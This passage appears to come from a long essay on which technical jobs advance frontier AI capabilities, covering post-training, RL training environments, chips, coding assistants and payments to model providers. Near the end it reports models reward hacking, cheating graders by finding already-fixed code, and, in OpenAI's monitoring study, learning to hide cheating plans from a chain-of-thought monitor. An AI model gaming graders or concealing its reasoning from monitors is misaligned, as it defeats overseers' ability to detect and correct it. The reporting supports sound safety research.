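Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023 to two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better way of dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. They measured progress on a scale where every doubling counts equally. An optimiser researcher is therefore unlikely to have found the next Transformer. Her work may still matter, because a 1.5-fold gain would let a company train the same model with two-thirds of the computation.

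The same experiments help to explain the "unclear" in the table. Expert 6 named better optimisers as bottleneck work but excused most academic research, and the researcher's project fits both descriptions. The answer depends on whether her method works in very large models, which a university can seldom afford to test. Small tests can mislead. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues set a harder target, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. But the gain from one widely used optimiser over an older one seemed to stay the same at every size they tried, so a small test of an optimiser may be a fair guide. However, their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the estimates for bigger models are extrapolations.

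The GPU programmer's case is easier to decide under the bottleneck rule, because his code makes training large models cheaper. Expert 6's allowance for work tied to today's hardware might apply, since code written for one generation of chips often needs rewriting for the next. That reduces the harm but doesn't change the conclusion about his job.

### What each rule misses

The novelty rule has a serious gap if people apply it to methods and ignore results. An engineer who keeps a giant training run going may invent nothing, yet scaling up familiar methods can produce a model better than any before it. The rule also doesn't cover copying. Expert 11 thought nobody should reproduce GPT-4 and release it in a way that gets round OpenAI's safeguards, but needed a separate condition to rule this out because a copy wouldn't beat the state of the art.

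The input rule has the opposite weakness, since it's hard to say where it stops applying. In *Will working here advance AGI?*, one person suggested that making information easier to publish and find was a job that lowered the risk. Another was considering working for an online archive of research papers and had heard that improving it too much might speed up machine learning. Both could be right. Logan Zoellner, who gave the opposite advice to most of the thread, argued that nobody can know whether compilers, hardware or even AI art will turn out to be the field that takes AI past the danger level. He concluded that there is little benefit in staying out of any of them and that people should work wherever they will get best at machine learning. That doesn't follow, because an engineer can be unsure which field will matter most and still have good reason to think that faster training code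 matters more than an issue-tracker.

The bottleneck rule handles this better because it is based on what is actually limiting progress. But the bottleneck changes, so the rule's reliability depends on how good the latest guess about it is. Expert 6 thought that aligning a language model made it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, so that kind of post-training wasn't bottleneck work. Now that post-training supplies more of the gains, someone who designs reinforcement learning tasks could pass a test based on Expert 6's examples and still be close to the centre of capability research.

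When applied to what a person releases, the disclosure rule misses an obvious case. A researcher who finds a better way to pretrain models at a frontier company and tells nobody outside would pass this rule but fail the other four. Expert 3 saw a legitimate use for secrecy only in a team that understands the dangers and can refrain from using an unsafe system. Expert 3 also expected most teams that promise to be private when it matters to publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" first and stop too late.

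The rule can also give false alarms. If the leading companies already have code as fast as the start-up's, releasing the start-up's code helps their competitors catch up but doesn't improve the best models. People who fear a crowded race will still object to the release, but those concerned only with when the first AGI arrives have less reason to.

### A ranking from worst to least bad

One answer in *Will working here advance AGI?* ranks jobs by how much harm they do. The list dates from before Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, merged with DeepMind:

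1. The worst jobs are on the capability teams of organisations trying to build AGI, such as Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI. The answer includes companies that call themselves alignment companies but really do capability research, and leaves out teams inside these organisations that do genuine alignment research.
2. Next comes pioneering machine learning research at a more general company, such as Facebook, even if the company isn't explicitly trying to build AGI.
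3. Below that are general-purpose tools for machine learning, including software such as PyTorch, which many researchers use to build models, chips designed for machine learning, and companies like Scale, which supplies training data.
4. "Somewhere deep below" is earning money for the parent companies, such as Facebook, Microsoft and Google, or investing in them. Some general computer engineering belongs here too.

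The writer thought that people in other jobs who give a reasonable fraction of their income to charity or to alignment work are probably doing more good than harm.

The list mixes the employer, novelty and input rules, and it improves on a table of "fine" and "avoid" by allowing for degrees. The optimiser researcher would come near the second group, despite working at a university, and the GPU programmer belongs in the third. The payroll engineer has no obvious place. She isn't on a capability team, and the closest match is earning money for a parent company, which puts her well below two people who would be fine under the employer rule.

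But the list doesn't show how far apart the groups are. Elsewhere in the thread, someone asked about Next Silicon, a company that made supercomputer chips not specially designed for neural networks. The person who replied guessed that 40 people joining it would be less risky than one person going into capability research. The company's plans were secret, but the guess gives some idea of the differences these people have in mind.

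### The objection that safety and capabilities overlap

Another user objected that solving alignment will require research that pushes the bounds of AI, so if everyone who worries about alignment avoids such research, the people most motivated to solve the problem will have excluded themselves. The list's writer replied that the two kinds of work are fairly easy to tell apart, contrasting most of what makes OpenAI money with Paul Christiano's work on making models transparent. The objector didn't find the distinction clear at all, and guessed that preventing an AI from producing racist garbage has a lot in common with preventing it from killing everyone.

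The objection is strongest at the top of the list. The writer had already exempted genuine alignment research, so the two were arguing about whether anyone can recognise it. The overlap matters less further down, where one can see without a theory of alignment that chip design advances capabilities more than selling advertisements for Facebook does.

Expert 9 also doubted that overlap makes alignment and capability work interchangeable. In this expert's view, much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but capability work rarely helps alignment except by accident.

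*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that researchers test how much a new safety method improves safety, and whether it also raises general capabilities, for example by checking the model's accuracy on a standard set of images. The paper calls such a side effect a "capabilities externality". Its main example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything the model has seen before. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better image model. The paper favours the methods that improve detection without making the model much more accurate.

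The same approach can split a vague goal into more specific ones. Making a model more truthful may mean making it more accurate, better at judging its own confidence, or more honest about what it represents internally. The paper counts accuracy as a general capability and recommends that safety researchers work on the other two.

This answers the objection better than insisting that the boundary is clear. It won't settle every case, because a method that doesn't change results on today's tests might still help capabilities later, and the paper itself says that greater capabilities can sometimes make a system safer. It also works best for someone who already has a method to test, and job applicants usually don't have one.

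### What an applicant can find out

The employer rule is the easiest to apply before accepting a job, because most companies trying to build AGI say so. If a company doesn't say whether it is, or if an applicant wants to know how careful it is, 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to its large expenditures and corporate deals than to what the company and its staff say.

An applicant can usually learn enough to apply the narrow input rule too, by asking what the team makes and who uses it. If the team releases its code freely, anyone can use it.

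An employer's policy on publishing research is also worth asking about at interview. University researchers can assume they will have to publish, since their careers depend on it. A company may later change its policy in either direction. One contributor to *Will working here advance AGI?* recalled that OpenAI originally planned to publish all its research and later backed away from the plan.

An applicant using the novelty rule can learn what a team is attempting but not whether it will succeed. The bottleneck rule is the hardest to apply because it requires a good understanding of what currently limits the best models, and frontier companies keep some of that information private. For alignment projects that might also affect a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommended discussing the work with other people first, and expected that most of these projects should go ahead.

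Job adverts help somewhat with this, but the job can change after the advert appears. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, 80,000 Hours removed a listing for a software engineer on a "Human Data Team" because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting. The charity has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other jobs during hiring. Anyone encouraged to do this should apply the rules again to the new job.

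## Technical jobs near the line

Pretraining research and bank fraud detection are easy to classify, but some technical jobs are harder because they look like ordinary engineering yet supply something frontier developers use. To classify one of these jobs, a person has to find out how developers use its output in a model and how much difference it makes. For several of them, the answer has changed since 2024.

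### Post-training

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked fine-tuning and applications below scale, data and algorithms because it expected those three to do more to improve the next generation of models. The charity added that better post-training makes better products, which attract investment that can pay for more fundamental progress. It was treating post-training's effect on capabilities as largely indirect. That was reasonable at the time, because most fine-tuning taught a model to present what it already knew as a helpful assistant would.

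A month later OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same problem many times. If three of 64 attempts succeed, the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other 61 less likely. The method doesn't require human-written solutions. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits such as checking its work and trying another approach after a dead end.

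Post-training engineers choose the problems a model trains on, write the programs that score its answers, and keep training stable as it scales up. Their work goes directly into frontier models, since customers use the weights that post-training produces.

Reinforcement learning took little computing power at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 100,000 chip-hours on it for R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025. That was 3.75% of what pretraining had taken, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). A year later, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) described a coding model from Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. The model received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the version before it, on the same pretrained base, and its post-training used more computing power than the base's pretraining had.

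Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the computing power for the May 2026 model went into Cursor's own further training, more than five times as much as went into the base model. The figure includes an extra round of pretraining on code. A frontier company with a much bigger base model would probably use a smaller share for further training.

The Composer models also give an unusually clear measure of the gains from later training, because Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same freely available base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In two months, the score on the harder tasks in Cursor's own test rose from 52.2% to 63.2%. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. That nearly matched one leading model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (69.4%), but was well below another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (82.7%).

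Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI thinks the company probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 still did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because of post-training. According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same post-training because expanding it takes many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and the company was short of time. In January 2026, the chip industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that major gains were coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning.

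Analysts disagree about how much that computing power improves models. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times more computing power to answer, its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the larger rise would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much computing power for training. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

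Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no figures for computing power, and that in smaller experiments a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one. That seems a good reason to distrust the 10,000 figure. It's also a reason to take post-training research more seriously, since the improvement came from a better method.

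*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a curve to the early part of a training run and uses it to predict the rest, which worked for a run of 100,000 chip-hours. Some methods levelled off at higher performance than others. A researcher who finds a method with a higher limit raises the performance that later runs can reach, which seems much like designing a better network for pretraining.

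Pretraining still matters a great deal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models that play chess, where a program can check every move, and found that how well a model did in pretraining predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. So the 2024 ranking should put pretraining and post-training work on the same level rather than reverse their order. It is still about right for an engineer who fine-tunes a finished model on one insurer's letters.

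### Training tasks and expert data

Reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of problems, and many companies now make and sell them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026. The product usually consists of an environment and tasks. The environment is where the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a website. Each task combines an instruction with a grader, usually a program that checks whether the model has carried out the instruction. For example, a task might ask the model to use a copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader would check the answer.

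Much of the work is setting the right difficulty. If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore want an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and may discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The grader also has to withstand cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a software bug may look up a later version of the software in which a human programmer has already fixed it. The founder of one environment start-up thought that writing good tasks depends more on subject knowledge and expert prompting than on machine learning skill. If so, an accountant or a biologist who uses these models a lot may be better at it than a machine learning engineer.

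Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data. They now sell environments too, as do many specialised start-ups. Scale AI, which was in the third group of the forum ranking, has moved in the same direction. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that reinforcement learning now makes up most of Scale AI's work, and that the company's customers include Google DeepMind and Meta. Such companies probably belong higher in the ranking today.

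A single task typically sells for between $200 and $2,000, and a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. A task sold without them can improve several companies' models, which matters to someone worried about a crowded race. Mechanize, one of the start-ups, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task it uses in training, so a bad task can waste more on computing than its purchase price.

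The total is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, spends tens of millions a year with vendors that specialise in coding and computer use. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a plan and the second excludes other kinds of vendor and whatever Anthropic builds itself. Both sums are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

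Spending is a poor guide to importance here, though. Barber and Denain call creating good tasks a key bottleneck, because more computing power achieves little without them. Some of their informants sell tasks and so have a commercial interest in this view. Dataconomy (2025), however, quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who has invested in an environment company, as optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning itself. Even if he is right, environments would keep their value, presumably because developers could use them with another training method.

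A more serious doubt is how far the skills transfer to other work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't help as much with other abilities. If that's typical, training a model on a thousand tasks about expense reports will make it good at expense reports but not much closer to general intelligence. But frontier companies are buying tasks across so many kinds of office work that the combined effect could be broad even if each batch has a narrow effect. The person writing expense-report tasks is making the most capable models better at something, which is capability research by the definition used here, though probably a minor instance.

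Three former Epoch AI staff started a public argument in 2025 when they founded Mechanize and said they wanted to bring about the full automation of the economy. Some people in the AI safety community were dismayed, partly because they had relied on Epoch as a neutral source and now suspected that its research had been helping capability work. The founders defended automation as a source of enormous wealth, and later argued that it will arrive more or less regardless of who holds back. The two sides disagreed about premise 1 of the five-step argument and about whether one company's restraint achieves anything, but neither doubted that good training tasks speed up progress.

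Part of this work may soon be automated. Cursor already uses earlier versions of its models to set up and check environments for later ones.

### Frameworks, chips and model serving

Framework engineers work on general-purpose software such as PyTorch, which frontier companies, hospitals and clothes marketplaces all use. Most improvements, such as clearer error messages that save students time, have little to do with large training runs. But code that lets thousands of chips share one training run is useful mainly to companies that have that many.

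FlashAttention is an improvement that did matter at the frontier. A Transformer repeatedly compares the parts of a text with one another, and earlier programs wrote the whole table of comparisons to a chip's slower memory and read it back. Tri Dao and colleagues (2022) reorganised the calculation to work on small blocks in fast memory, which gives the same result while moving much less data. Their code trained GPT-2, an early language model, up to three times as fast as a widely used alternative. They did the work at universities and released it freely, and developers of large models adopted it. The invented GPU programmer's project is similar enough to suggest that his case is plausible.

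Serving looks more like applied work because it happens after training. A serving engineer tries to produce each answer faster and with fewer chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time.

But reinforcement learning has made serving part of training, because a model must generate all those attempts before a program can score them. When estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%, since generating text keeps chips less busy. If generation takes 70% of the time in a reinforcement learning run, an engineer who doubles its speed shortens the run by 35%, and the company can then do about 50% more training with the same chips.

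Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor used the systems of Fireworks, a company that serves models for other businesses, for reinforcement learning. An engineer who joined Fireworks to make chatbots answer faster could have ended up improving a coding model's training without changing jobs.

Cheaper serving also affects what people can do with existing models. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. The causes include faster serving, distillation, better chips and more concise reasoning. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it costs $500 two years later. If Ord is right that recent gains depend on long and expensive reasoning, the people who make reasoning cheaper determine how soon those gains become affordable, and they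 may matter almost as much as the people who train the models.

A chip designer's work can benefit every developer who can buy the chip. One way to speed up a chip is to let it calculate with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs close to 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. DeepSeek did much of the pretraining for its V3 model, the base for R1-Zero, in 8-bit arithmetic. Expert 6 named this kind of efficiency improvement as bottleneck work, and it's among the clearest examples of work outside the frontier companies that advances AI capabilities.

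Chip design is less of a concern mainly because a new chip usually takes years to go from design to large-scale use, so a designer who starts today will have no effect on the next few generations of models. People who expect AGI within two years should therefore worry less about chip design than those who expect it in ten, although people with shorter timelines worry more about most capability work. The kind of chip matters too, since someone who designs processors for hearing aids adds nothing to the computing power available for frontier training, even if the hearing aid runs a small neural network.

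### Coding assistants

A coding assistant combines a model with a harness, the software that shows the model the relevant files, lets it run commands and passes back the results. Many people who build harnesses don't train models. Their customers are mostly ordinary programmers, but some are AI researchers, who also write a lot of code. A better assistant may let a researcher set up a comparison between two training methods in an afternoon instead of a week.

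Epoch AI's *AI software progress* presents Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa's analysis of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The share of working days on which contributors added code that counted as very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Lee and Kwa treat this as a sign that AI was helping.

This is only one project, and its contributors are unusually keen on such tools. A change in who works on it could account for some of the rise. More code also doesn't mean proportionately faster research, because a researcher who is waiting for chips to run experiments gains little by writing the next one sooner. But AI systems now do part of the research themselves, using the same kind of harness, so better harnesses probably matter more than they did when they only saved typing.

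Work on a harness can also affect a model's weights. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by reinforcement learning inside a simulated version of its own harness. It also uses customers' interactions as a reward signal, and can release an improved version of the model several times a day. At such a company, an engineer who redesigns how users accept or reject a suggestion may also change the training data.

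How much a coding assistant contributes to AI research depends heavily on its intended customer. An assistant that writes formulas for accountants will contribute very little, but one that is advertised to machine learning teams and tested on machine learning tasks is close to being a research tool. Most coding assistants fall between these, and a worried applicant could ask how much of the revenue comes from frontier companies and how much of the team's time goes into training models.

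### Application companies that train their own models

The Transformer came out of work on an application. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it first on translation from English into German and French. Few people choosing between jobs in 2016 would have picked machine translation as the field most likely to bring AGI closer. But the team was designing a new method, so the novelty rule would have applied to its work. An engineer who connected an existing translation system to a travel website in the same year would not have made a comparable contribution.

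A company can also move from applied work into frontier AI. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that used AI to predict markets. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips for a side project, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek*, the fund used AI models to build a portfolio of 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, before it announced in 2023 that it would pursue AGI. It made the announcement in April and started DeepSeek a month later, according to another profile in Fortune (2025). DeepSeek's researchers later devised GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that many other developers have used. A machine learning engineer at High-Flyer in 2020 had an applied job by any of the five rules, but within three years the same group was training frontier models.

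Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, is a Chinese social media company whose users share shopping and travel tips. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 the company's model dots-note-3.0 scored full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before.

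Xiaohongshu's perfect score means that a company known for lifestyle posts had a research team working at that level, which a job applicant might not have guessed from the app. It doesn't put Xiaohongshu ahead of the frontier companies, because the test had become too easy to separate the best models. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. It adds that an investor gave the questions to four other leading models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that all four scored a perfect 42.

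Cursor's change is the best documented, and it took less than a year. The company first gave programmers access to other developers' models. Its researcher Federico Cassano explained the decision to train its own by comparing a model to a storage drive with limited space. On that view, a model for programmers can use most of its capacity for programming. Composer 1.5 appeared in February 2026, and Composer 2 in March. Composer 2 caused some embarrassment because Cursor hadn't mentioned that it was built on Kimi. A Cursor executive replied that only about a quarter of the computing power in the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

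Cursor then began building a model from scratch. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* describes it as about the size of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using ten to twenty times as much computing power as Cursor's earlier models, and meant for more than coding. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed its product Grok Build on 30 November. Someone who joined Cursor to design menus in a text editor now works for a frontier developer, so under the employer rule their job has changed from "fine" to "avoid", even though their work is the same.

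These three cases are conspicuous, but most companies that use AI will never train a large model. Depop, for example, has no evident reason to. Cursor had several reasons to train one: its product depended almost entirely on the quality of the underlying model, its suppliers sold competing products, and its users generated the data it needed. Relying on those suppliers was risky. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) says OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but temporarily extended it that day.

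An applicant can look for the same conditions elsewhere. A company that has bought thousands of chips or is hiring reinforcement learning researchers has probably already begun capability research. Someone who wants to avoid that research can still take a job there, provided they are willing to leave if the company's plans change.

### Safety research that makes models more useful

Alignment researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, but the method also proved very valuable commercially. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175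 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

The smaller model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, which was what customers had been missing, but it wasn't more knowledgeable. 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. The charity still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which parts do.

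*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls such cases "safety-capability entanglements". It argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. It adds that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, disagreed that safety research at these companies is harmful on balance and said that even a non-safety role there could be the best next step for some readers.

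The entanglement argument is convincing about RLHF but less so as a generalisation. Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't make the model more useful, and neither does a study showing that a model behaves worse when there are no signs that it is being monitored. The reply also doesn't specify which safety projects the charity would advise against, and someone choosing a project needs a way to identify those projects in advance.

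In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a capabilities externality, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* had proposed checking one method at a time, to the tests that safety researchers use to measure progress. They collected many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always does better on the safety test, and 0 means that capability does not help predict the safety ranking.

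Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. Models had been improving on these tests largely because they were improving at everything. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) had no strong positive correlation with capability. The correlation was strongly negative for tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a safer model is one that knows less. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting general capability gains as safety progress, and recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures that don't automatically improve with capability.

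This is useful, but a high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score well on the test, which doesn't prove that a given safety project speeds up AI. The problem may just shrink without special effort, in which case the project would be more a waste of time than a danger. A low correlation doesn't show that a problem is important, either. Job applicants can best use the finding by asking a team whether a bigger model with no safety work would do just as well on whatever the team measures.

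People who write tests face a more direct problem because developers can train models on those tests. One of Barber and Denain's informants thought the best people to build training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. Prime Intellect, an environment company, pays outsiders to turn prominent benchmarks into environments. An employee of another start-up estimated that customers ask for training environments ten to twenty times as often as for benchmarks.

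The risk that a test will advance capabilities depends on what it measures. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model to do better on a test of bioweapons knowledge, but many would like a model that can carry out AI research by itself, so a test of that ability is riskier. An evaluator who builds such a test can reduce the risk by keeping the tasks private and publishing only the scores, though the frontier company whose model is tested may still learn a good deal from the test.

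Newer work on cheating by models shows how closely the aims of safety and capabilities work can coincide. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as its predecessor and found that it became more prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. The company used automated monitoring to find and diagnose the problem. Safety researchers see a model that deceives its grader as an early version of one that deceives its supervisors, while the post-training team sees it as a waste of expensive chips. Better monitoring helps both groups, so a frontier company would pay for it even without any concern about catastrophe.

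In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a reasoning model's intermediate steps for plans to cheat. This caught far more cheating than monitoring the model's actions alone. They then made the monitor's output part of the training score. A little of this training made the model better behaved and more capable, but with more, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and continued to cheat, which made the monitor much less useful.

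Someone offered a job building such monitors should therefore ask how the company plans to use the output. If people use it to investigate and fix faulty tasks, the work improves the next model without weakening the monitor. If the company feeds it directly into the reward, the engineer may be helping to build a more capable model that is also harder to supervise.

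## Indirect effects of applied work

Most applied jobs are further from frontier research than a job at Cursor or Fireworks. For example, a travel company might use Claude to answer customers' questions about their bookings. Its engineers write instructions for Claude, connect it to the booking system and check its answers. They don't train models, so they can contribute to frontier progress only indirectly, by bringing Anthropic money, evidence that AI sells or information about how people use Claude, or by later going to work there. Premise 4 of the five-step argument holds only if these effects are small.

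### Payments to model providers

The travel company pays Anthropic for every token. Anthropic spends some of that money on the chips that process the company's requests, and some on salaries, marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The rest can pay for experiments and training runs, which may produce a better model.

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier it had kept 12 cents and 2 cents. Revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing power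 for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in all of 2025.

Anthropic’s revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra estimates in *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, that the company was earning at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

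OpenAI has published nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach $20 billion by the end of that year. It also expected revenue of at least $100 billion in 2028, when it still planned to lose $47 billion. The best guide to its research spending is the forecast mentioned earlier of roughly $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. These forecasts may be badly out of date. The same article gives Anthropic's ambitious revenue target for 2026 as $15.2 billion, and Anthropic earned more than twice that in nine months.

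Extra money doesn't quickly increase the supply of chips, but it lets frontier companies buy a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Revenue and investment had allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their computing power faster than the total supply grew.

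### A customer that pays $2 million a year

If the travel company pays $2 million a year to a provider with annual revenue of $30 billion, it supplies 1/15,000 of that revenue. An engineer responsible for a tenth of the company's use accounts for 1/150,000.

Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in the spring of 2026 and had reached $47 billion by May, according to Fortune (2026). At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year. The travel company's share of that revenue is one part in 34,000, and the engineer's is one part in 340,000. With Sacra's figure of $80 billion, the shares are one part in 40,000 and one in 400,000.

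The shares shrink as Anthropic grows, but the dollar amounts stay the same. At 36 cents per dollar, $2 million corresponds to about $730,000 of computing power for research and internal use, and the engineer's tenth to $73,000 a year, which is probably more than the engineer gives to charity.

A $2 million customer is also larger than most. About 1,900 customers had spent at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers, whom Anthropic didn't name, supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Each supplied about 5% on average, so an engineer responsible for a hundredth of such a customer's use would account for about one part in 2,000 of Anthropic's revenue.

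All these figures are averages, but a worried engineer needs to know what would change if the travel company's payments stopped. At present, very little might change. Anthropic stated in a filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), that "customer demand exceeds available compute". If the travel company left, Anthropic could sell the same capacity to another customer or, since it runs all its computing as one shared pool, use the chips for research. If it would use them for research, the travel company's requests are slightly delaying research today, while its payments help Anthropic buy more chips later.

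Some of the money also reaches other developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore supports both Anthropic and Amazon, which each train models.

#### If the company uses a free model

If the travel company switches to Kimi, the open-weight model that Cursor built on, and runs it on rented chips, it pays neither Anthropic nor Moonshot, which developed Kimi. Its money goes to whoever owns the chips, and some of it eventually reaches Nvidia. A little may still reach Anthropic, because Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

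Free models also put pressure on prices. Anthropic said lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may be partly responsible. So a company that switches to one stops paying its previous provider and may also help other customers negotiate lower prices.

But Moonshot can point to even a non-paying user when it looks for investors. Someone who cares only about when the first AGI arrives has a reason to prefer the free model, but someone who fears a crowded race has less reason to, because Moonshot is one more competitor.

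#### If investors pay for the research

Customers used to cover only a small part of Anthropic's costs. The revenue and operating losses below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Operating costs are the sum of the two, and the share that customers covered is revenue divided by operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by customers |
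|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | 96% |

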